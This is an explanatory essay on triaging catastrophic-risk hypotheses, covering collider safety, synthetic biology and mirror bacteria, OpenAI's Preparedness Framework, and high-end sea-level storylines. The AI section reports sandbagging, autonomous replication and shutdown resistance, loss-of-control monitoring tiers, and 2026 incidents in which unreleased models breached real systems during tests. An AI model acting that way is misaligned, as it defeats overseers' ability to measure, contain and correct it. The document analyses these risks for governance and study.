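The difficult term is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. A flawed safety argument can still reach the right conclusion, and for most strange new experiments the risk is presumably tiny even if the official argument is worthless. If P(X|not A) in the example were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the possible flaw would make no difference. Nobody has frequencies for this term either, so the formula replaces one unknown probability with another. It's still useful because it gives reviewers a reason to stop refining a risk estimate once it is much smaller than the chance of a mistake.

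A sound upper bound on a catastrophe's probability may still be too weak to dismiss the scenario. The physicist Adrian Kent showed this in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), which discussed an earlier collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts everything it touches. One group of physicists had used astronomical evidence to show that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million. Kent noted that, with six billion people alive, this bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. These figures don't show that the collider was dangerous, and there were theoretical reasons to think it was perfectly safe. But the astronomical bounds alone were not strong enough to set the scenario aside.

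Any argument against a scenario might be wrong, so critics need more than that possibility to justify keeping the scenario under consideration. Hansson proposed tests for deciding when such a bare possibility deserves attention.

### Bottlenecks in synthetic biology

The block in the collider scenario was unlikely to change because it depended on stars. In biology, many blocks depend on what scientists can currently do, so they may change. In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine ranked about a dozen harmful uses of synthetic biology (the engineering of living things from designed genetic parts) by relative concern. The ranking appeared in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a report requested by the Department of Defense.

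The committee assessed each use on four factors. Usability of the technology covers how easy and cheap the methods are and how quickly they are advancing. Usability as a weapon covers production, delivery and the likely number of casualties. Requirements of actors covers the expertise, money and organisation an attacker would need. Potential for mitigation covers a government's ability to deter, recognise and trace an attack and to limit the damage. The committee weighed the factors by judgement, without a formula. It did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to attack, which would have required intelligence about intentions.

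Re-creating known disease-causing viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and engineering microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body ranked among the highest concerns. Creating entirely new pathogens ranked much lower because nobody could reliably design one. Spreading a genetic change through the human population by inheritance also ranked low, since humans reproduce so slowly that an attacker would have to wait centuries for the result.

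Some of those low rankings will stay valid much longer than others. A better laboratory method will not shorten a human generation, but the inability to design new pathogens could disappear within a few years. The committee therefore listed the bottlenecks that held each use back and the developments that might remove them. This list has probably stayed more useful than the ranking, since a reader today can check which bottlenecks still hold and update the order.

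Ranking by present feasibility places a use that is not yet possible near the bottom, even if it would be far worse than the others. Such a use may get no attention until the bottleneck is gone, and by then it may be too late to discourage the research that removed it.

### Mirror bacteria

A warning in December 2024 concerned such a case. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one form of each. No one has made a mirror bacterium, which would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued that nobody should. Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell herself but gave up the project.

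The group included specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and synthetic biology. Many began as sceptics and looked for a reason why a mirror bacterium would be harmless. Their argument can be set out as a pathway, although the marks here are simplified.

| Step | Mark | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody builds a living mirror bacterium | Supported by theory | Chemists have made mirror molecules, but never a whole cell |
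| It leaves the laboratory | Demonstrated | Ordinary microbes have escaped many times |
| It finds enough food | Supported by theory | Some nutrients have no left or right form |
| It infects people, animals or plants | Supported by theory | Many immune defences depend on the shape of molecules |
| It persists and spreads | Supported by theory | Its natural enemies would find it hard to infect or digest |
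| Medicine and containment fail | Partly assumed | Some drugs might work, but nobody can treat an ecosystem |

The scenario depends most on the step from exposure to infection. Immune systems recognise many invaders by whether the invader's molecules fit their own, and a mirror molecule may not fit. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the enzymes that normally break proteins down and tend to provoke weak antibody responses. People born without certain immune defences can die of infections that most people never notice. Adamala and colleagues inferred that a mirror bacterium could be lethal to a wide range of hosts.

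A sceptic can dispute several of the marks. A mirror bacterium might grow too slowly on the food available to it, and parts of the immune system might still respond, for instance to the damage it caused. The technical report considers such obstacles and treats none of them as dependable. But results from single proteins may not hold for a whole organism, and the most direct test would require building a mirror bacterium. Researchers can study parts of the pathway with harmless substitutes, but some of the uncertainty will probably remain as long as nobody builds one.

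The first step, creating a mirror bacterium, is the only real obstacle, and it is temporary. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought this was at least a decade away and would need heavy investment. By the 2018 committee's reasoning, that would justify a low ranking. Adamala and colleagues concluded instead that the time to stop was before the capability existed and before many careers and companies depended on it. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extremely dangerous.

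That conclusion is easier to accept because the precaution would sacrifice little. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. Suppose that the research lost to a ban on mirror organisms would be worth 100 lives, and that the ban would prevent half of the 100 million deaths a catastrophe would otherwise cause. By the inequality p > C / (rL), the ban would be justified if the probability of catastrophe were above 1 in 500,000. A ban that also stopped a useful branch of chemistry would be justified only at a higher probability.

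Most of the argument since then has been about where to draw that line. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror cell was still far beyond anyone's reach and that fear of one should not halt research on the molecules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. These positions are compatible in principle. The harder disagreement is about research that falls between molecules and cells, because some components that would be valuable in medicine would also bring a mirror cell closer.

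### Persuasive detail

Writing out a pathway also makes the scenario more believable, because each added step makes it easier to picture. But adding conditions to a story can never make it more probable. Judging the more detailed story to be more probable is a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a test of professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations,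 and the forecasters seem to have judged how good the explanation was.

People make the mistake less often when they think in numbers of cases. In another of their experiments, about a health survey, 65% of participants made it when they answered in percentages, compared with 25% when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. This suggests that a triage team can guard against the mistake by asking how many of 100 escaped microbes would find food, and then how many of those would infect somebody.

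Each uncertain step in a pathway makes the whole pathway less probable. If a pathway has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole pathway has a chance of about 26%. But people who find every step likely may well think the outcome is likely too.

An analyst can also underestimate the risk. A pathway is only one way a catastrophe hypothesis could come true, and blocking it leaves the others open. Ten independent pathways that each look negligible, with a 3% chance apiece, have a combined chance of about 26%. Splitting a pathway into many steps can also make it seem less likely than it is, particularly if the analyst gives each step a cautiously low probability and forgets that the steps tend to succeed together. For example, a laboratory that can manage the hardest step can usually manage the easier ones.

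For this reason, it's safer to use the pathway to look for blocks than to multiply probabilities along it. A block justifies setting a hypothesis aside only if it covers the whole hypothesis. The white dwarf evidence does this for black holes that grow dangerously fast, because it counts against them however they are made, but it doesn't help with strangelets.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI applies causal screening in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), which it uses to decide which dangerous AI capabilities to test for. The framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives a capability full attention, as a "tracked category", only if the resulting risk meets five criteria.

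| Criterion | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal pathway from the AI capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in this area reaches the level of severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 |
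| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm strikes at once, or there is no feasible remedy |

Three categories qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the system itself). OpenAI tests for these before each major release and sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Capabilities that fail a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm may become "research categories", for which OpenAI promises to work on scenarios and tests.

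Unlike most of the criteria, which concern the danger, measurability depends on the state of the tests. Its effect is clearest for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a model to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down. The previous version of the framework tracked this ability under a category called model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split that category, keeping self-improvement on the tracked list and making autonomous replication a research category. It explained that the accounts of how replication would cause harm were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological capabilities a research category, partly because nobody can fully study how nuclear weapons are made outside a classified setting.

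The criterion is defensible, because a company that promises to hold back a model once it crosses a threshold needs a way to tell when that has happened. If nobody can test for the threshold, the promise may be empty. In triage terms, autonomous replication moved from "act" to "investigate", which is reasonable for a hypothesis with several assumed steps. But the move is not evidence that the danger has shrunk. A capability could become more threatening while its tests remain poor, and the framework sets no deadline for improving them.

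OpenAI gives a partial answer elsewhere in the same document. For sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, the company may use a cautious upper estimate of those abilities. An agency could likewise assume the worst about other unmeasured steps until someone shows otherwise. This would be expensive if applied to everything, but it avoids assuming that a step is blocked because nobody has tested it.

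Persuasion disappeared from both lists. OpenAI said that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed societal solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that needing help from society does not excuse the company from studying the risk. It also quotes o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which called the explanation "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended at least a research category. The model's opinion is fairly weak evidence, but the objection is sound, because a research category exists for risks that nobody yet knows how to handle.

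Regulation has brought back some of the missing categories. The EU Code of Practice names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In Chin's summary, the features that guide the choice of risks include severe impact, high speed, a tendency to cascade and difficulty of reversing the harm, but not whether the risk can be measured. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to meet the EU code and a Californian law, covers all four risks. Its threshold is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

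OpenAI has two lists, and loss of control appears by name on only one of them. The governance framework sorts models into three tiers for this risk, based on how autonomous and deceptive they can be. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It has no tiers for manipulation. Adding a category to a list obliged OpenAI to report its progress, but did not make the category easier to measure.

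The framework also describes a useful rule for doubtful cases, which is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when this cannot be ruled out. OpenAI says it has sometimes done this even without direct evidence. The burden of proof shifts in the same way in the warning about mirror bacteria, where the lack of a dependable block was enough to justify restraint.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the older list. One of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and there was early evidence that another, Astra, might have reached the highest threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded, which included pausing part of its training for two weeks and planning to revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite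 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, had also found evidence that its models breached real systems during tests.

These incidents demonstrated a step in a loss-of-control pathway that had previously been assumed, in which a model escapes its test environment and breaks into someone else's computers. The later steps, in which the model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown, still need their own evidence. But the incidents occurred in an area where OpenAI had considered the scenarios too immature to track, and they provided some of the evidence that its tests had not.

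OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses the same three tracked categories. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI places both new models at the top threshold for cybersecurity and at the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra is also the first generally released model to reach the lower threshold for self-improvement. Autonomous replication still has no threshold of its own.

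## Setting worst cases from physical limits in climate science

In many climate scenarios, nothing blocks the causal pathway. For example, greenhouse gases warm the planet, which melts ice and raises the sea. Planners need to know how far and how fast the sea could rise, and physics can limit both even when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the extremes. In 2008 the glaciologist Tad Pfeffer and two colleagues calculated how fast glaciers would have to flow to raise the sea by various amounts before 2100. They concluded that a rise of more than 2 metres was physically untenable, because too much ice would have to pass through too few outlets. Later researchers have been less sure of that limit, but they can debate it without first agreeing on probabilities.

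### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives IPCC authors separate scales for two kinds of uncertainty. "Confidence" expresses how far to trust a finding, given the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and runs from very low to very high. Only "likelihood" is a probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

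Authors should give the most informative statement their evidence supports. If they know only the direction of a change, they state the direction and, where possible, their confidence in it. With better evidence they can give an order of magnitude, then a range. They should give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and authors may not use it to mean they don't know.

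These rules keep weak numbers out of the reports, but they can make a worst case hard to find. Under high emissions, the IPCC's likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 is about 0.6 to 1.0 metres. A planner who takes 1.0 metres as the worst case is mistaken, because a likely range can leave out as much as a third of the probability. Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* explains that this range also covers only processes that scientists already understand well. Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, argues that the confidence framework concentrates on avoiding false alarms and so risks missed warnings.

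In 2021 the IPCC partly filled this gap by adding a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline for sea level. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an extreme outcome could unfold, given without a probability. The label is misleading because the IPCC's definition also covers outcomes whose probability is not well known. At a workshop in November 2025, scientists objected that readers would think the IPCC had assessed the likelihood and found it low, and they proposed the term "High Impact Potential" events instead (IPCC, *Progress Reports*, 2026). The change would help with triage, since an official who sees "low likelihood" may put a hypothesis near the bottom of the list even though nobody has shown that it is unlikely. The IPCC's next assessment will have a chapter on such events.

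### How to build a storyline

*Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) gives reasons for using storylines but no fixed procedure for building them, though its examples follow a similar sequence. The researcher starts with a damaging event or a decision that could go badly. One example is a flood in the Swiss Alps on 10 October 2011, which weather models had failed to forecast.

The next step is to reconstruct how the event happened. A cold front had left deep snow in the mountains. Two days later a warm front arrived with a narrow band of very moist air, and rain and meltwater ran off together. Mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Compound events like this one can do severe damage even when neither component is very extreme.

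The researcher then separates the drivers that scientists understand well from those they don't. Physicists are confident that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. They are much less confident about how winds will change, and climate models disagree about this. Averaging the models can hide the danger. If one model projects that a region will get much wetter and another that it will get much drier, their average shows little change, an outcome that neither model projects.

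In a storyline, the researcher fixes the uncertain driver at a stated value instead of averaging, then works out what follows. If the winds of October 2011 returned in a warmer climate, they would carry more moisture into the Alps. Other storylines can assume different winds, but each has to be internally consistent, so the researcher can't choose the worst value for everything. For example, warming should make rain on snow less common in autumn and more common in winter. Frozen winter ground would shed water faster, but colder snow would need more heat to melt. A winter storyline has to include both effects, even though the colder snow would reduce the flood.

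The last step is to trace the storyline's consequences and test a possible response. In the Upper Colorado River Basin, researchers and water managers used three regional climate simulations to test a water supply system with and without a legal change to how water is diverted. Their "hotter and drier" storyline also included dust on the snow, beetle infestations and wildfires, because these could accompany the heat and affect the water supply.

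New York's experience before Hurricane Sandy in 2012 is mixed evidence on whether such work changes decisions, because the storylines seem to have prompted a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. A 1995 study simulated flooding from hypothetical storms and identified the South Ferry subway station as at high risk. The city still opened a new station there in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood defences. Sandy flooded it, and it did not reopen until 2017. But the studies also informed emergency plans, and before the storm the transit authority removed electrical signal equipment from tunnels that were likely to flood. Shepherd and colleagues think this may have saved weeks of disruption.

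### High-end sea-level rise

To estimate a high-end rise in sea level, researchers divide the rise by cause. Seawater expands as it warms, mountain glaciers, Greenland and Antarctica lose ice, and people move water between land and sea by pumping groundwater and filling reservoirs. For each cause, researchers look for the highest contribution they can defend, using models, observations, evidence from ancient climates and sometimes formal surveys of experts.

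Antarctica is the hardest part. Floating ice shelves hold back its glaciers, and nobody knows when the shelves will collapse. Much of West Antarctica's ice also rests on ground below sea level that slopes down towards the interior. As the edge of the grounded ice retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes further retreat, a process called marine ice sheet instability. The IPCC's storyline combines earlier collapse of the shelves with this instability, a second instability involving ice cliffs, and faster ice loss from Greenland.

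Researchers must also decide how to combine the parts. Suppose the central estimates add up to 0.8 metres, and the high-end values exceed them by 0.1 metres for expansion, 0.1 for glaciers, 0.2 for Greenland and 0.5 for Antarctica. If all four go badly together, the excesses simply add up, and the total is 1.7 metres. If they vary independently, they are unlikely all to go badly at once, and a standard approximation gives

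0.8 + √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.4 metres

The truth probably lies between the two, because the same warming drives all four parts but local conditions affect each differently. The choice makes a difference of about 30 centimetres, which is a lot for someone designing a sea wall.

In 2022 an international group of sea-level specialists published high-end estimates for planners. The timing of ice-shelf collapse was especially important to these estimates. For about 2°C of warming by 2100, the group's high-end rise was 0.9 metres by 2100 and 2.5 metres by 2300. Horton and Grandey later combined projections from models and experts into a single probability distribution, with results reported in Space Daily's *Global sea levels could rise up to 1.9 meters by 2100*. US federal agencies use five scenarios, and *Sea Level Projections From the IPCC 6th Assessment Report* calls the highest very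 pessimistic.

| Estimate | Rise by 2100 | Rise by 2300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPCC likely range, high emissions | 0.6 to 1.0 m | |
| IPCC storyline, very high emissions | Approaching 2 m | More than 15 m |
| 2022 high-end estimate, about 5°C of warming | Up to 1.6 m | Up to 10.4 m |
| Horton and Grandey, very likely range, high emissions | 0.5 to 1.9 m | |
| Highest US federal scenario | 2.0 m | |

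Horton and Grandey's range is much wider than the IPCC's partly because it is a very likely range, which has to cover at least 90% of the probability, while the IPCC's is a likely range, which has to cover only 66%. Several high-end figures for 2100 are close to 2 metres, but the groups draw on many of the same ice models and experts, so their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would.

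The estimates for 2300 differ far more, and recent work suggests that the main uncertainty about West Antarctica is when it will lose its ice. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Antarctica's future beyond 2100* (2025) reports that high emissions make it virtually certain that the ice sheet in West Antarctica will eventually collapse. ICCI's *Today's Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025), in which a network of ice specialists summarises the same research, gives a rise of up to 6 metres by 2300. It also reports that high and low emissions lead to similar rises before 2100 and very different ones afterwards. A planner who looks only as far as 2100 would therefore miss most of the benefit of cutting emissions.

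### The dispute over ice cliffs

The highest figures depend heavily on marine ice cliff instability, a process nobody has directly observed. If an ice shelf collapsed quickly, it could expose a cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff would break and expose another behind it, and the retreat might sustain itself.

In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) trace the early projections to a single model. In that model, ice cliffs started to fail at 80 metres above the water, and those taller than 100 metres retreated by 10 metres a day. The model's developers based this rule on limited observations of two glaciers. In 2016 they projected that Antarctica could add 1 metre to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2300. They later cut these figures to about 0.35 metres and 9 metres.

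Morlighem and colleagues used a newer rule, derived from detailed simulations of how ice bends and breaks. Under this rule, cliffs are stable up to 135 metres, and taller cliffs fail faster as their height increases. The team put the rule into three ice-sheet models, removed the entire floating shelf of Thwaites Glacier at once, and ran the models for 100 years. The front hardly moved, because the glacier sped up without the shelf and carried new ice to the front about as fast as the cliff lost it. The faster flow also stretched and thinned the ice, which lowered the cliff.

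Thwaites sits in front of a deeper basin, where a cliff could be taller. In a second experiment, the team forced the glacier to retreat inland for 50 years before removing the shelf. The front then retreated slightly and stopped. The team had chosen most settings to favour collapse, yet the cliff would have needed to lose ice 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

The result makes a runaway cliff collapse this century much less likely but does not rule it out. The newer rule probably underestimates how fast cliffs break, as its developers acknowledged, and the models leave out the large flat icebergs that also break off glaciers. ICCI's *With Taller Cliffs, Marine Ice Cliff Instability Accelerates Ice Loss from Antarctica* (2021) describes modelling in which cliffs of 135 metres or more did speed up ice loss. Sun and Gudmundsson tested the original cliff rule in *The potential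 of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited* and found that a model needs a grid finer than 2 kilometres to give reliable answers.

Hektoria, a glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula, retreated 25 kilometres in 16 months, including 8 kilometres in two months, faster than any glacier previously recorded. Richter (2025), in *Antarctic glacier shows fastest retreat in modern history*, reports that a section of thinned ice floated off its bed and broke apart. Jeremy Bassis, a co-author of the Thwaites paper, commented that the worst cases might be less implausible than some people thought. The retreat shows that ice can be lost very fast by a mechanism other than cliff collapse, so evidence against cliff collapse is not enough to dismiss rapid ice loss in general. Hektoria is small, however, and its retreat is not evidence that tall cliffs collapse in a chain. ICCI's *Without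 Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a paper that warns that ice-sheet models miss some processes and may underestimate sea-level rise.

### Outcomes nobody can confirm or exclude

In 2010 the philosopher Gregor Betz argued that when scientists cannot give probabilities, they can still sort outcomes by whether they are possible, meaning consistent with what is already known. They can show that some outcomes are possible and rule out others. They can describe the rest but neither confirm nor exclude them. A sea-level rise of 1 metre by 2100 belongs in the first group. A rise of 20 metres by then belongs in the second, because ice cannot flow that fast, and a rise of 2 metres driven by collapsing ice cliffs belongs in the third.

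It makes sense to let outcomes in the third group, which have been neither shown to be possible nor ruled out, count towards cheap decisions but not expensive ones. They can justify research, or building a sea wall on foundations strong enough to support a taller one later, but moving a city should require stronger evidence. Ignoring the group would treat these outcomes as impossible, and would exclude the most outcomes where scientists know least, because they can confirm fewer consequences of a process they understand poorly. Giving the group full weight would let any outcome that someone can imagine and nobody can rule out determine the budget.

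The climate scientist Judith Curry turned Betz's groups into a scale from 1 (strongly supported by theory and evidence) to 0 (impossible). The numbers are not probabilities. Outcomes between 0 and 0.1 are "borderline impossible", meaning that experts dispute whether they fit existing knowledge. Curry defines three kinds of worst case. A plausible worst case uses at most one borderline impossible assumption. A possible worst case uses several but survives attempts to refute it. A conceivable worst case sets every input to its worst value and does not survive such attempts, so Curry considers it only of academic interest.

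The scheme shows clearly how many doubtful assumptions a worst case contains. Its weakness is how it treats disagreement among experts. Curry says that serious disagreement about whether a scenario is possible justifies calling it borderline impossible. A scenario that half the experts accept could then get the same grade as one that almost all reject, and a few determined sceptics could lower a scenario's grade without new evidence.

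The scale also handles chains of events differently from probability. Curry draws on the economist George Shackle, who held that two events together are only as surprising as the more surprising of the two, assuming the other has happened. By that rule, a chain of six mildly surprising steps is only mildly surprising, although its probability may be small. Counting doubtful assumptions partly corrects for this, but Curry concedes that the count can mislead when some of them hardly affect the outcome.

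Curry has long argued that the IPCC understates uncertainty, and her critics mostly object to that broader claim. In 2011, Gabriele Hegerl and other climate scientists replied that an article by Curry and Peter Webster misrepresented how the IPCC had dealt with uncertainty about the causes of warming. Another common complaint is that sceptics treat uncertainty as a reason to delay cutting emissions, although it also means outcomes could be worse than expected. These objections don't count against sorting outcomes by possibility, but they do suggest that the sorting should involve people who disagree about climate policy, because the borderline cases depend so much on judgement.

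### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman took the opposite approach to extreme outcomes. In 2009 he argued that a cost-benefit analysis should give them probabilities even though nobody can know those probabilities objectively, and that the extremes might then outweigh everything else. His "dismal theorem" combines two assumptions. The first concerns how welfare falls as people get poorer. A common formula is

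U(C) = −1/C

where U is welfare and C is consumption as a fraction of today's. Halving consumption costs 1 unit of welfare, halving it again costs 2 more, and n halvings cost 2ⁿ − 1 in total.

The second assumption is a "fat tail", which means that the probability of an extreme loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. Weitzman showed that limited data alone can produce one. Even if the true distribution is a normal curve, whose extremes are very rare, an analyst has to estimate its width from the data available. The true curve may be wider than those data suggest, and allowing for this gives the analyst's own distribution a fat tail.

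If Pₙ is the probability of n halvings, each row of the table adds Pₙ(2ⁿ − 1) to the expected loss. The fat tail is Pₙ = 0.01/n³, and the thin tail is Pₙ = 0.01/2^(n²−1).

| Halvings | Welfare lost | Added by fat tail | Added by thin tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.01 | Almost nothing |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1.3 | Almost nothing |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 400 | Almost nothing |

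With the thin tail, the probability shrinks faster than the loss grows, so the total is finite. With the fat tail, the loss eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the total is infinite. (Weitzman's own result concerned the value of passing on a little extra consumption to the future, which becomes infinite for the same reason.)

The infinity comes from cases that make no sense. Ten halvings would leave people with less than a thousandth of what they consume today, so everyone would starve long before the twentieth. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that the formula gives a dead society a welfare of minus infinity, when it should be zero. Weitzman accepted that the loss needs a limit, but the result depends on where it is set. Stopping the sum at 30 halvings instead of 20 makes the total more than 250 times larger.

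William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under strong conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the harm from losing consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that reasoned this way would spend almost any amount to reduce a tiny chance of extinction from an asteroid, which no society does. Nordhaus also found that his own economic model produced a catastrophe only when he combined a very sensitive climate, very severe damage and a failure to respond. Real governments can learn and cut emissions faster, but they may not learn in time, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and ice sheets respond slowly.

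Nordhaus is right that climate change does not have an infinite expected loss. Weitzman's more modest point, that an analysis can depend mostly on the part of the distribution with the least evidence, is easier to defend. Infinite expected losses would not help with triage anyway, because if sea-level rise and engineered pandemics both had one, the calculation could not rank one above the other.

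### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in "Climate Endgame" that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They called for more work on warming of 3°C or more by 2100 and on how it might lead to global catastrophe. They defined global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. An earlier analysis had found that researchers study high temperatures too little relative to their estimated probability.

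Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. In their view, research already relied too much on scenarios with very high emissions, which had become implausible as energy policy and technology changed.

Both sides can be right because they are describing different gaps. Extreme emissions may be common in the literature while research on social collapse remains rare. For example, a scientist can run a crop model with very high emissions and report a fall in yields without asking what governments would do if several major harvests failed in the same year. The reply by Burgess and colleagues is a good reason not to treat the highest emissions as the expected future, but a weaker reason to ignore high temperatures, since the climate may be more sensitive than expected.

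Baum argues that uncertainty makes climate change more likely to count as a global catastrophic risk. Suppose the threshold for a global catastrophe is 4 units of harm above the central estimate, and the possible harms follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 1 unit, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 1 in 32,000. If it is 2 units, the chance is about 1 in 44. The central estimate is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from greater uncertainty.

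The arithmetic is sound, but Baum draws the strong conclusion that a risk should count as potentially catastrophic until research rules this out. Under this rule, the hypotheses that scientists understand least would tend to qualify most easily. The rule may be sensible for climate change, where much of the mechanism is well established, but it would be a poor way to shorten a long list of speculative dangers.

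Baum argues more convincingly that moderate warming would need a longer chain of events to cause a catastrophe than extreme warming would. With 20°C of warming, heat in many places would exceed what the human body can bear. Toby Ord had doubted that even this could end humanity's prospects, because some coasts and high ground would stay cool enough to live on. Baum replies that people might still fail to survive there, for instance if the soil were too poor to farm. More moderate warming would have to act less directly, perhaps through food shortages, war or disease. Baum finds the same pattern in nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. An early model projected cooling of up to 35°C, and later ones about 10°C. Scientists still take nuclear winter seriously, but the harm from the milder version depends more on how societies respond.

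### Ranking storylines

Storylines of the same kind are easy to rank by severity: a sea-level rise of 2 metres is worse than a rise of 1 metre. Planners can also rule out storylines that are inconsistent, such as one that requires very cold snow and very rapid melting at the same time. The Swiss civil protection office writes three storylines of increasing severity for each danger it prepares for, which gives planners a common scale for floods and power failures.

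Ranking storylines by how much time they leave to prepare is often most useful. Suppose a port can cope with up to 1 metre of sea-level rise, and a new barrier would take 30 years to plan and build. The port must start by 2040 if the sea reaches that level in 2070, but can wait until 2120 if it does so in 2150. The faster storyline ranks first, however likely it is, because the port must decide sooner whether to prepare for it. The port can also watch for signs of which storyline is coming true.

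However, storylines cannot be ranked by probability, and writing more of them does not help. An ice sheet collapse described in ten storylines is not ten times as likely as an outcome described in one. Shepherd and colleagues mention rough labels, such as a note that at least one similar event has happened somewhere in the world. This is useful for floods, but it can't distinguish between two events that have never happened. A government choosing between a sea wall and a vaccine stockpile could have an excellent storyline for each and still not know which to fund first.

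## Scoring scenarios by likelihood and impact

The most common way to compare dangers as different as a flood and a disease is to score every scenario separately for likelihood and impact, then plot them all on a grid called a risk matrix. One of the best-documented examples is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It was published on 14 July and contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

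### From scenario to grid

Each risk has an owner, usually the government department that handles the subject day to day. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the risk that seems plausible after excluding the extremes. If every department does this, nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. The period is two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. Next, the owner assesses the harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that expert panels, each with an independent chair, challenge the results. Finally, officials plot the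 risk on a five-by-five grid.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths, on the health agency's scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 0 to 40 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited | 41 to 200 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate | 201 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant | 1,001 to 5,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 5,000 |

The last column comes from the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which applies a similar method to 22 health risks. Some of its impact thresholds differ from the register's.

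Attacks are harder to score than accidents because they depend on an attacker's decisions. A version of the method from about 2016, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gave attacks a score for "plausibility" instead of a percentage. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes a newer approach, in which officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. They combine these into a percentage using a standard scale of probability terms from intelligence work, which allows attacks to be placed on the same grid as floods.

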